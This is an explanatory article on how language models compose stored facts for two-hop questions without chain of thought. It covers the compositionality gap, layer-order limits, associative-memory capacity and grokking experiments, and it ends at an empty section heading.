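# Composing stored facts without written steps: multi-hop recall in language models and the limits of lookup-table memory

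## Two-hop questions and what a single forward pass can do

Language models learn a very large number of facts in training and can usually repeat them when asked. A multi-hop question requires the model to chain several facts together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses a standard example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", to contrast two ways of answering. A model can write out that the performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono, or it can reply "Yoko Ono" directly. Models often fail to answer directly, even when they can name the performer of *Imagine* and, in a separate question, John Lennon's spouse.

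Some terms first. An atomic fact is one association of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). If each relation is a function from subjects to objects, then a two-hop question asks for

$$e_3 = r_2(e_2), \quad \text{where } e_2 = r_1(e_1).$$

Here $e_1$ is "Imagine", $e_3$ is Yoko Ono, and $e_2$ is John Lennon, the bridge entity, whom the question depends on but doesn't mention. A k-hop question chains k facts in the same way. In chain of thought (CoT), the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer. In latent reasoning, it combines the facts internally and answers immediately.

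*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 right on either hop alone, but only 11 or 12 on the composed question. They usually erred by answering with the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases, the model seems to have completed the first hop and then stopped.

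### Layers in a fixed order

A forward pass is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then go through a series of blocks in a fixed order, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token position separately). An unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

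Each position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Layers don't overwrite it. They read from it and add their output to it, so that block $l$ computes

$$h_l = x_l + \text{Attention}_l(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = h_l + \text{MLP}_l(h_l).$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions: it reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of a later one. The facts themselves seem to sit mostly in the MLP layers of a few neighbouring blocks, according to earlier work that Balesni and colleagues cite. (Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had much less success in understanding them, so the best-understood part of the transformer is not the part that holds most of the facts.)

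In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six LLaMA and Pythia models process prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found evidence that early layers retrieve John Lennon at the position of "Imagine", attention in the middle layers carries critical information to the last position, "is", and later layers then retrieve Yoko Ono there.

This route works only if the model stores the second fact in a later block than the first. Suppose it identifies John Lennon, the bridge entity, in block 20 but stores the fact about his spouse in block 10. By then the computation has already passed block 10 and can't go back, so the model can't use the second fact even though it has stored it.

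Balesni and colleagues reason that if training spread facts uniformly over the layers, any two would be in the right order half of the time, so a model whose only obstacle was order should get around 50% of two-hop questions right. They treat this as a lower bound, since a model may hold the same fact in several places. If each fact had two copies in random, distinct layers, the model would fail only when both copies of the spouse fact came before both copies of the performer fact. This happens in one arrangement in six, so the expected accuracy would rise to about 83%.

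Layer order therefore can't be the whole explanation where models do far worse than this. Balesni and colleagues tested the point directly by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on invented facts, letting only layers 0–12 learn the first-hop facts and only layers 12–24 learn the second-hop facts. The model's loss on direct two-hop answers stayed close to chance level, so the right order is necessary for this route but not sufficient.

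Models may also reach answers by other routes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions of up to four hops and found cases in which the final answer became readable in earlier layers than the bridge entities. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject around layer 6. This suggests that the model didn't derive the answer from the bridge entity, though their probe may miss bridge entities in the early layers. They saw no such inversion in two-hop questions, which fit better with the simple account in which the model finds the bridge entity first.

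### Why writing the steps down helps

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name enters at the bottom of the network as an ordinary embedding and can pass through every layer, including block 10, which stores the fact about the spouse. The two-hop question becomes two one-hop questions, and the order of the facts in the layers no longer matters. The name also has the same form as in the training text about John Lennon, whereas in latent reasoning the later layers must use an internal vector.

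*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, makes the same contrast in terms of depth. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in its activations, while written steps serve as external memory and extend the computation beyond that limit.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) examined multi-hop questions that models got wrong despite passing separate checks on the underlying facts and sub-questions. Allowing a chain of thought recovered 70–75% of these failures. This suggests that in most of them, the model has the facts in usable form and the problem is how it uses them when answering. The remaining 25–30% need another explanation.

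### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the problem its usual measure in 2022. The compositionality gap is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers every single hop correctly:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of cases with both hops and the composed question right}}{\text{number of cases with both hops right}}.$$

The condition in the denominator excludes failures caused by missing facts. If a model hasn't learned about "Imagine", its failure on the two-hop question doesn't count. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three small models above, answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 composed questions, a gap of 40%. When the same 20 questions were phrased differently, it answered 14 correctly, a gap of 30%. The gap varies a lot in samples this small.

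The original measurement tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and those models consistently failed on compositions whose individual hops they could solve. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement with newer models and a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic and translation. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with the GPT-3 results because the newer study used short input-output examples instead of full questions.

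### Shortcuts

A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that skips the bridge entity, so a small gap doesn't prove that the model composes facts.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in text, and a model that has linked the two will give the right answer without retrieving the year. It could even answer correctly without using her name, because "United States" is a good guess for any prompt that ends in "the country of".

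Researchers can test for some of this by deleting parts of the question. Biran and colleagues threw out a case if the model still said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They also found that the subject and answer occurred together at least once in a public training corpus for 85% of the celebrity questions from Press and colleagues.

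That 85% counts opportunities for a shortcut, which a model may not have used. For better evidence, Yang and colleagues compared their filtered questions with a set that had nearly the same mix of relation types but no protection against shortcuts. Models composed facts about three times as often on the unprotected set. Some of this difference could come from the filter selecting more obscure pairs of entities, although both sets count only cases in which the model knows both hops. Shortcuts do not explain everything, because the best models of 2024 still succeeded on the filtered questions in more than 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, compared with roughly 6% when it was a year.

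### Two ways to look inside

Since right answers are ambiguous, much of the research looks for the bridge entity in the model's activations. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. It takes the residual stream $x_l$ after some layer and applies the model's own last step to it:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)\,W_U\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used this on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the song title, and checked whether it was higher than with a different song in the prompt. In LLaMA-2 7B it was higher in up to 71% of cases, depending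 on the layer, where chance would give 50%.

The logit lens can miss entities that a model represents. Biran and colleagues found bridge entities in early layers where a projection onto the vocabulary did not rank them near the top. With the lens, Khandelwal and Pavlick saw a clear trace of the intermediate word when Llama 3 3B translated the antonym of a word into Spanish, but no trace of the director when the same model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. They interpret this as a sign that the model maps the film directly to the year. The result would look much the same if the model represented the director in a form that the lens can't detect, although their additional checks with another decoding method and with interventions also support a direct mapping.

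Finding a trace with the lens also doesn't show that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by replacing one internal activation with one from another run or layer, continuing the forward pass, and checking whether the output changes. Biran and colleagues used a version called back-patching on questions where the model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. They inserted an activation from a later layer at an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure depends on picking the best pair of layers for each question after the fact, so it's an upper bound on what back-patching could repair. Still, we would expect this result if the model often retrieves the bridge entity too late.

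### Expressing, learning and generalizing

"Can transformers compose facts?" can mean three things: whether any setting of the architecture's weights performs the composition, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the solution extends to facts that the model has never seen in a composed example.

A sufficiently large transformer can express a two-hop composition. If the lower half of the network stored every fact and the upper half stored a second copy, the order problem would disappear, though the facts would need twice the storage. Longer chains are harder because each additional hop needs more layers.

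Training does not necessarily teach a model to answer two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, which had to answer a two-hop question about birth years. The prompt gave the facts in seven short sentences, so the order of stored facts could not cause errors. Guessing would give 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

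*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes even more clearly between what a model can express and what it learns. It tests looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. When the training loss covered only the answer, two of the three variants got almost all of these questions right. When it covered every token, as in ordinary language-model training, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models still recalled both facts. Suitable weights evidently exist for this architecture, but the usual training objective moves the model toward them and then away.

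Testing generalization requires a training set in which the experimenter knows exactly which facts were used in compositions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. The model saw every atomic fact in isolation, but only some, the in-distribution (ID) facts, also appeared in two-hop examples. The rest were out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. The model fitted its two-hop training examples quickly. After much longer training it also answered new combinations of two ID facts perfectly, and later still it improved on questions with an OOD fact as the first hop and an ID fact as the second. With an OOD fact as the second hop, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, even though the model had learned all of those facts individually.

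## Chaining two lookups in an associative memory

A simple mathematical model of memory helps explain how a network can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. The model stores all the facts in one weight matrix, and we can follow the result of the first lookup into the second to see where the process fails.

### Storing facts in a matrix

Let's leave relations aside at first, so that each entity simply points to one other: "Imagine" to John Lennon, and John Lennon to Yoko Ono. Each entity $x$ has two vectors of $d$ numbers. Its input code $e_x$ represents it when the memory looks it up, and its output code $u_x$ represents it when it is the result of a lookup. If $f(x)$ is the entity that $x$ points to, the linear associative memory is the matrix

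$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top .$$

Each fact contributes one term, a $d \times d$ matrix built from its two codes. To look up an entity $a$ that points to $b$, we multiply $W$ by the input code of $a$:

$$We_a = u_b\,(e_a^\top e_a) + \sum_{x\neq a}u_{f(x)}\,(e_x^\top e_a).$$

If the input codes have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, $e_a^\top e_a$ is 1, the other products are 0, and the result is exactly $u_b$. This kind of memory goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen and others in 1972. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which treats a layer of an image-generating network as such a memory, calls the idea foundational in neural networks.

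At most $d$ vectors can be at right angles to each other in $d$ dimensions, so this exact version can hold only $d$ facts. Random codes avoid this limit. Two random vectors of length 1 have an inner product of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 when $d$ is 1,000, so a very large number of them can be nearly at right angles. But $We_a$ now contains a little of every other output code as well as $u_b$, so we take the output code $u_y$ with the highest score $u_y^\top We_a$ as the answer.

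Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, applied this view to transformer weights. They showed that in a simple setting where the codes stay fixed at random values, gradient descent on next-token prediction leads to a weighted version of the same sum, $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_j e_i^\top$, plus a remnant of the initial matrix that has little effect.

### How many facts fit

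Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti then studied how the error of such a memory depends on its size. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives their result for facts whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\beta$. After $T$ training examples, the error is about

$$T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + d^{-c},$$

where $c$ depends on how heavily the memory weights frequent facts over rare ones. More data shrinks the first term only, so the dimension sets a floor on the error.

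Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the plain sum $W$ can recall all of $n$ facts if $d^2$ exceeds $n$ times a power of $\log n$. Since $W$ has $d^2$ entries, its capacity is roughly linear in the number of parameters. They proved the same for a network with one hidden layer, and showed that no memory can do much better, because storing $n$ facts with $M$ possible answers takes at least $n \log M$ bits. Their result for the matrix assumes that no two entities share an answer. If many do, as when thousands of people were born in London, the capacity can fall to about $d$.

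Two groups have since found the exact threshold for random codes. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large $d$ some matrix recalls all $n$ facts if $d^2$ is above

$$d^2 = 2n\log n$$

(with the natural logarithm), and that below this value no matrix does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently derived the same threshold with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified version of the problem in which each input has its own set of competing answers. With $d = 1{,}000$, the formula gives about 46,000 facts in a million weights. The formula becomes exact only as $d$ grows, and the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained held somewhat more facts than it predicts.

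Barnfield and colleagues explain the threshold with a short heuristic. The right answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such random scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above zero. Setting this largest score equal to 1 gives $d^2 = 2n\log n$.

The plain sum needs $d^2 > 8n\log n$, four times the lower threshold, so with $d = 1{,}000$ it can store about 13,000 facts. At the lower threshold it still answers a typical query correctly, but a few of the $n$ queries will fail. Barnfield and colleagues reach the lower threshold by reserving a small share of the coordinates to correct only the failing queries. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix raises the score of each right answer to just above that of its strongest competitor, whereas the plain sum leaves the scores of right answers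 widely scattered.

### The result of one lookup is the wrong key for the next

All of these results concern a single lookup. To find out whom the performer of "Imagine" married, we need to look up the result of the first lookup. Suppose the first one worked perfectly and returned exactly $u_b$, the output code of John Lennon. Multiplying by $W$ again gives

$$Wu_b=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,(e_x^\top u_b).$$

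The second lookup returns Yoko Ono only if the product $e_b^\top u_b$ is large compared with the others. But the matrix stores the fact about Lennon's spouse under his input code $e_b$, and the first lookup returns his output code $u_b$. If the two are unrelated random vectors, their product is around 0.03 in size and as likely to be negative as positive, just like the product of $u_b$ with any other entity's input code. The second lookup then returns noise even when the matrix holds only these two facts, so extra capacity wouldn't help.

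A transformer also naturally starts out with unrelated codes, since its embedding and unembedding matrices are generally separate. Bietti and colleagues point out that the layers in between have the same effect, because weight matrices are random before training, and multiplying a code by a random matrix produces a new vector nearly at right angles to the old one.

The first of two ways to repair the mismatch is to share codes, so that $u_x = e_x$ for every entity and the result of any lookup can serve directly as the next key. Some language models use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, but this fixes the mismatch only in a one-layer memory. In a deep network, the second lookup happens in a middle layer, where the keys have to match the form that earlier layers have given the entity.

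The other is a translation matrix between the two lookups,

$$T=\sum_b e_b\,u_b^\top ,$$

which turns each output code into the corresponding input code. If the codes are unrelated, $T$ is a dictionary with one entry for each entity, and it has the same capacity limits as $W$. An entity without an entry stays untranslated. If instead every output code is the same rotation of its input code, $u_x = Re_x$, then the single matrix $R^\top$ translates all of them without error, including entities that played no part in learning it. Both kinds of translation would look the same on the entities used in training.

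### Noise over two lookups

Matched codes are still not enough for chaining two lookups when the memory is fairly full. For example, a memory might use shared random codes with $d = 1{,}000$ and store $n = 10{,}000$ facts as a plain sum. The figures for this example come from the formula for $W$ and a Gaussian approximation, not from an experiment.

For a single lookup the memory is comfortably large enough, since $d^2/(n\log n)$ is 10.9 and the plain sum needs 8. Each of the other facts adds its output code to the result with a random weight of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and that code overlaps with any one readout direction by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ again. Ten thousand random contributions of size $1/d$ add up to an error with standard deviation

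$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{d} = 0.1 .$$

The largest of 10,000 such errors is about 0.4, well below the signal of 1. By Barnfield and colleagues' estimate, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 lookups fails is around 0.1%.

The recalled vector is much noisier than this suggests. The error in each direction is small, but over a thousand directions the errors add up to a squared length of $n/d = 10$, compared with 1 for the code of John Lennon. More than 90% of the vector's squared length therefore comes from other facts. This noise does no harm if the next step picks the highest score and discards the rest, but a second linear lookup takes the whole vector as input.

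Multiplying by $W$ again stretches the noise by another factor of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the error in any one direction becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}=\frac{n}{d^{1.5}}\approx 0.32 .$$

Smaller terms that this formula leaves out bring it to about 0.36. The largest of 10,000 errors is now between 1.2 and 1.4, while the signal is still 1, so some unrelated entity will usually score higher than Yoko Ono. The memory would correctly answer almost every one-hop question but only about one in seven two-hop questions.

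Linear chaining works when the memory holds fewer facts. With 2,000 facts instead of 10,000, the error after two lookups would be about 0.11, and the right answer would normally score highest. The error after $k$ linear lookups is about $(n/d)^{k/2}/\sqrt{d}$, so a chain of $k$ lookups can handle around $d^{1+1/k}$ facts, ignoring logarithms. That is $d^2$ for one lookup, $d^{1.5}$ for two, and close to $d$ for long chains, which is no better than codes at exact right angles. A translation matrix that works as a dictionary counts as another lookup and adds its own noise. Optimizing $W$ for single lookups would not obviously help either, because that goal depends only on which score is highest, not on what else the vector contains.

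The usual remedy is a nonlinear step that cleans up the vector in the middle. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) describes a general form for such memories,

$$z = P\,\sigma(Mq),$$

where $Mq$ compares the query $q$ with every stored key, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ strengthens the best matches relative to the rest, and $P$ reads out whatever goes with them. If $P$ returns the stored vectors themselves, the memory turns a corrupted code into a clean one. If it returns other items, the memory can in principle produce chains. In the example, John Lennon's code would match the noisy vector with a score near 1 and nearly all others would stay below 0.5, so a cut-off there leaves little except his code. The error after the second lookup is then back to 0.1. This simple clean-up is expensive, since $M$ holds 10,000 codes of 1,000 numbers each, ten times as many numbers as $W$.

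Chain of thought solves the problem of layer order, and it also removes the mismatch and the noise. When the model picks the token "John Lennon", it discards the rest of the vector, and the name comes back as a noise-free input code. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, describing each written step as a fresh fetch from the table of embeddings.

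### Adding relations

So far each entity has pointed to only one other. But John Lennon has a birthplace and a profession as well as a spouse, so the key for the second lookup has to be the pair (John Lennon, spouse). An attention layer can add the entity's code $e_s$ and the relation's code $q_r$ at one position. A linear memory $W$ then returns $We_s + Wq_r$, so each candidate's score is the sum of a number that depends only on the entity and one that depends only on the relation. Bietti and colleagues note that such a memory can't store an output specific to one combination of entity and relation.

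Suppose that Ana was born in Lisbon and lives in Paris, while Bruno was born in Paris and lives in Lisbon. Asking where each person was born and where each lives gives four questions, and in each one the correct city must outscore the other. If all four answers were right, the sum of the four scores that should win would be larger than the sum of the four that should lose. But each city should win once and lose once for each person and for each relation, so the two sums contain the same terms and are equal. Therefore, no linear memory can answer all four questions correctly.

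Nichani and colleagues found an exception for cases in which no two relations share an answer, as with presidents and capitals. The memory can then map each entity and each relation to a mixture of all its answers, and only the right answer appears in both the entity's mixture and the relation's. Family relations don't meet this condition, since the same woman can be one person's mother and another's spouse.

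In the general case the memory needs a nonlinear layer, which a transformer's MLP layers provide. The simplest design has one hidden unit for each fact. The unit for (John Lennon, spouse) adds the input's match with each of the two codes and is active only if the total is well above 1, which requires both to match. Its output weights contain the code of Yoko Ono. Nichani and colleagues proved that facts can also share hidden units, so the number of parameters only has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, instead of being $d$ times larger.

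The same threshold can clean up the middle vector. In the numerical example, the unit for Lennon's spouse would receive a total input of about 2 after the noisy first lookup, while the units for other people's spouses would mostly receive less than 1.5. A threshold between these values usually picks the right unit, so a nonlinear second lookup doesn't need a separate clean-up layer before it.

The second lookup still has to happen in a later layer than the first. Ravfogel and colleagues give an explicit $k$-layer construction for questions with $k$ hops, $N$ entities and $R$ relations. In each layer, attention fetches the next relation, and an MLP with width proportional to $NR$ matches the entity-relation pair and outputs the next entity. Any fact may be needed at any hop, so every layer stores the complete table of facts.

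They also proved a lower bound on the size of a transformer that answers such questions without chain of thought. When the embeddings are small, the bound is roughly the size of one copy of the facts, however many hops there are, so it doesn't show that storing the facts more than once is necessary. A looped transformer avoids this repetition by running the same layers again. Larger embeddings, which can contain information about an entity's facts, also reduce what the other weights have to store, but such embeddings no longer fit the lookup-table picture.

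### Why single facts don't teach a model to chain them

A lookup memory can therefore compose two facts in one pass. The result of the first lookup has to match the keys of the second, either because both use the same codes or because a translation maps one to the other. Unless the memory is fairly empty, a nonlinear step has to remove noise between the lookups. An ordinary transformer also needs the second fact stored in a later layer than the first, so it generally needs a second copy of the table.

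None of this makes single facts easier to recall. Take any memory that has learned all its facts, rotate every output code by the same rotation $R$, and replace $W$ by $RW$. All scores stay the same, because

$$(Ru_y)^\top (RW)\,e_x = u_y^\top We_x ,$$

and so does the training loss. Whether the second lookup works, on the other hand, depends entirely on the rotation. If the input and output codes are separate, a loss that covers only single facts can't favour matched codes over mismatched ones. It doesn't reward a clean middle vector either, since the model picks the highest score at the end anyway, and a second copy of a fact takes up capacity without being needed for recall.

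Gradient descent tends toward some solutions over others with the same loss, so training might still arrive at matched codes, though not when the codes are fixed and random. Every term that training adds to the matrix of Bietti and colleagues has the form $u_j e_i^\top$, with an output code on the left and an input code on the right, whereas a translation matrix consists of terms $e_b u_b^\top$, with the order reversed.

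The outcome seems to be the same when the representations are free to change. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on separate facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$. If a model treated $a$ as a stand-in for $b$, its representations of the two would be similar. In a GPT-2 model, their cosine similarity was 0.016 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and the model got none of the two-hop questions right although it had fitted the single facts. Xu and colleagues also proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the two representations stay nearly at right angles and two-hop accuracy stays at chance. Their two-hop prompt contains only $a$ and the second relation, so it tests whether the model applies the facts about $b$ to $a$ and does not directly test whether it can do two lookups in sequence.

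Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, used activation patching to test the link between the two lookups more directly. They gave a GPT-2 model a subject and the first relation, and took the internal vector from which it would predict the bridge entity. They then inserted this vector into a second prompt containing the second relation, replacing the bridge entity's own vector. If the model treated the two vectors as equivalent, it should have produced the final answer. It failed completely for facts it had seen only in isolation. They argue that nothing in the training data had required the model to represent the bridge entity the same way as an output and as an input.

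Both experiments used bare symbols, and both groups found that adding examples that map an entity to itself changes the result. Ordinary text may contain similar examples, since models also learn from it to copy and restate names. The experiments therefore suggest that learning facts one by one doesn't in itself make the codes match, but we can't conclude from them that the codes in large pretrained models are mismatched.

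Training produces a translation between codes when the task requires one. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of letters in which each of a few trigger letters was always followed by the same letter, chosen anew for each sequence. To predict what comes after a trigger, the model has to find the letter that followed it earlier in the sequence. In two-layer models, the first layer learns to copy each letter's code to the next position in a changed form. The second layer has to match the current letter's ordinary code with the changed one, so its weights store pairs that link the two codes of the same letter. Two-layer models reached over 99% accuracy with a fixed set of triggers, while one-layer models reached about 55%. With a fixed set, however, the mechanism worked only for letters that had been triggers in training, whereas it worked for every repeated letter when the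 triggers varied from sequence to sequence.

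## Small transformers that learn composition after long training

Composed examples, unlike single facts, reward a model for learning to chain its lookups. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on single facts and compositions to see whether they would learn a rule for composing facts or just memorize the examples. The models memorized the examples first and learned a rule much later, but the rule worked only for facts that had already appeared in some composition.

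### The experiment

The data came from a random knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, each with a different relation leading to a random entity, so there are 40,000 atomic facts. Each entity and relation is a meaningless symbol with its own token. Because the links are random, the graph has no systematic correlation between first and last entities that a model could use as a shortcut.

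Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 95% of the facts to the in-distribution (ID) set and 5% to the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts, and for each one the model had to predict the object from the subject and the relation. It also contained two-hop examples, in which the model had to predict the final entity from a subject and two relations, without being shown the bridge entity. Every two-hop training example combined two ID facts.

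The main run had about 274,000 two-hop examples, 7.2 times the number of ID facts. An ID fact leads to an entity with about 19 ID facts, so about 722,000 ID compositions are possible, and the model saw 38% of them. The ID test drew its questions from the rest, so the model had seen both facts in other compositions but never together. The OOD test used questions in which both facts were OOD.

The model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a residual stream of 768 numbers. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly, both atomic and composed. Until then, its accuracy on the ID test never exceeded 9.2%.

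Wang and colleagues kept training after the model had fitted the training data almost perfectly, and ID accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect too. This took around 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. At 512 examples per step, the model needed about 23 passes through the data to fit it and more than a thousand to generalize. Such delayed generalization is called grokking. Power and colleagues had discovered it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks, and Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to observe it in reasoning over stored knowledge.

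OOD accuracy, by contrast, stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps. The model could recall nearly all of the individual OOD facts, so its compositionality gap on them was 100%.

Neither result depended much on details of the model. Larger transformers needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern. In another variant, each entity had a two-token name, like a first and last name, and many entities shared a first or last name. The model generalized later when more entities shared a name, but it always generalized on the ID test and never on the OOD test.

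### The ratio of composed to atomic facts

The delay depended strongly on the inferred-to-atomic ratio,

$$\phi=\frac{\text{number of composed training examples}}{\text{number of ID atomic facts}}.$$

Every composed example uses one ID fact as its first hop and one as its second, so φ is also the average number of times an ID fact appears in each role. In the main run, φ was 7.2, and the model generalized sooner at higher values. At φ = 18, the training set contained about 95% of all possible ID compositions, and the model reached 96.7% on the ID test before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalization was hardly delayed.

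Adding composed examples also enlarges the dataset, and earlier work on grokking had proposed that generalization begins above a critical dataset size. To separate the effect of φ from that of dataset size, Wang and colleagues held φ at 9 and varied the number of entities, which changes the number of atomic and composed examples in proportion. The gap between fitting and generalizing, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its size.

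The experiment does not separate the effect of the ratio φ from the effect of the share of possible compositions that the model saw. Every entity had 20 facts in all of these runs, so fixing φ also fixed that share, at a little under half. We would need graphs with more or fewer facts per entity to tell the two apart.

### How the trained model finds the answer

Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to see how a model trained at φ = 9 computes its ID answers. In their data format, the "Imagine" question would be the three tokens "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse". To test the layer-5 vector at "performer", for example, they would run the model again with a different relation in place of "performer", copy the resulting vector into the original run, and check whether the answer changed. They did this for each layer and position on 300 training examples,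 at many points during training.

After grokking, the computation had three parts:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up the performer of "Imagine" and leave John Lennon in the vector at "performer".
2. At "spouse", the lower layers just preserve the relation. Changing the song or the first relation makes no difference to what the lens reads there at layer 5.
3. The layers above 5 combine John Lennon with "spouse", look up the second fact, and produce Yoko Ono at the last position.

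This is the two-lookup design that the theory of associative memory suggests, with one table of facts in the lower layers and another in the layers above. Zhang and colleagues repeated the setup at φ = 7.2 and also found the transition between the two hops at layer 5.

The upper half developed late. When the model had just fitted its training data, replacing the layer-5 vector at "performer" had very little effect on the answer, but the effect grew considerably during grokking. The second relation also became easier to read at layer 5. Wang and colleagues infer that the model at first mostly memorized each composed example as a direct link from the three input tokens to the answer, then gradually built the second lookup.

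The lens alone would have been misleading here, because it showed the bridge entity at "performer" from the start of grokking. Attention can't reach later tokens, so the vector at "performer" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows, and the atomic fact (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) already trains the model to predict John Lennon from that vector. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the bridge entity was readable in over 90% of ID cases while the model was still only memorizing.

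### Why the model stops relying on memorized answers

Wang and colleagues use an idea from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) to explain why a model would change its method after it already gets every training example right. According to that account, grokking occurs when two kinds of solution fit the same data and the more efficient one takes longer to learn. Training finds the less efficient solution first and later moves to the other.

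As a rough measure of cost, Wang and colleagues count how many facts each solution has to store. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts and $A_{\text{ID}}$ the number of ID facts among them. A model that memorizes everything stores the atomic facts and every composed example, so

$$N_{\text{mem}}=A+\phi A_{\text{ID}}.$$

A model with two lookups stores all atomic facts in the lower layers, and a second copy of those that serve as a second hop in the upper layers:

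$$N_{\text{gen}}\le A+A_{\text{ID}}.$$

For the graph in this experiment, the counts are as follows.

| φ | Composed examples | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored with two lookups (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 |

Memorizing requires storing about twice as many facts as two lookups do at φ = 3.6, and about nine times as many at φ = 18. This would explain why the model generalizes sooner at higher φ. Doubling the number of entities in the graph doubles both counts and leaves their ratio the same, which would explain why the size of the data made so little difference.

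The model has enough capacity to keep memorizing. Its eight layers have roughly 57 million weights, and a simple linear memory would need only about 8 million to hold 313,600 associations. Something in training must therefore cause the switch. One cause is weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and so makes solutions that need large weights in many places harder to maintain. Wang and colleagues also point to gradient descent's tendency toward simpler solutions. If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should speed up grokking, and in their experiments it did. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the effects of φ and data size, which they had already observed when they proposed it.

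The argument uses the number of stored facts as a proxy for a solution's efficiency, which Wang and colleagues did not measure in the trained weights. Weight decay also can't be the only cause, because grokking can still occur without it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* acknowledges this and claims only to explain at least part of grokking when weight decay is present.

### Why the OOD facts stay out of reach

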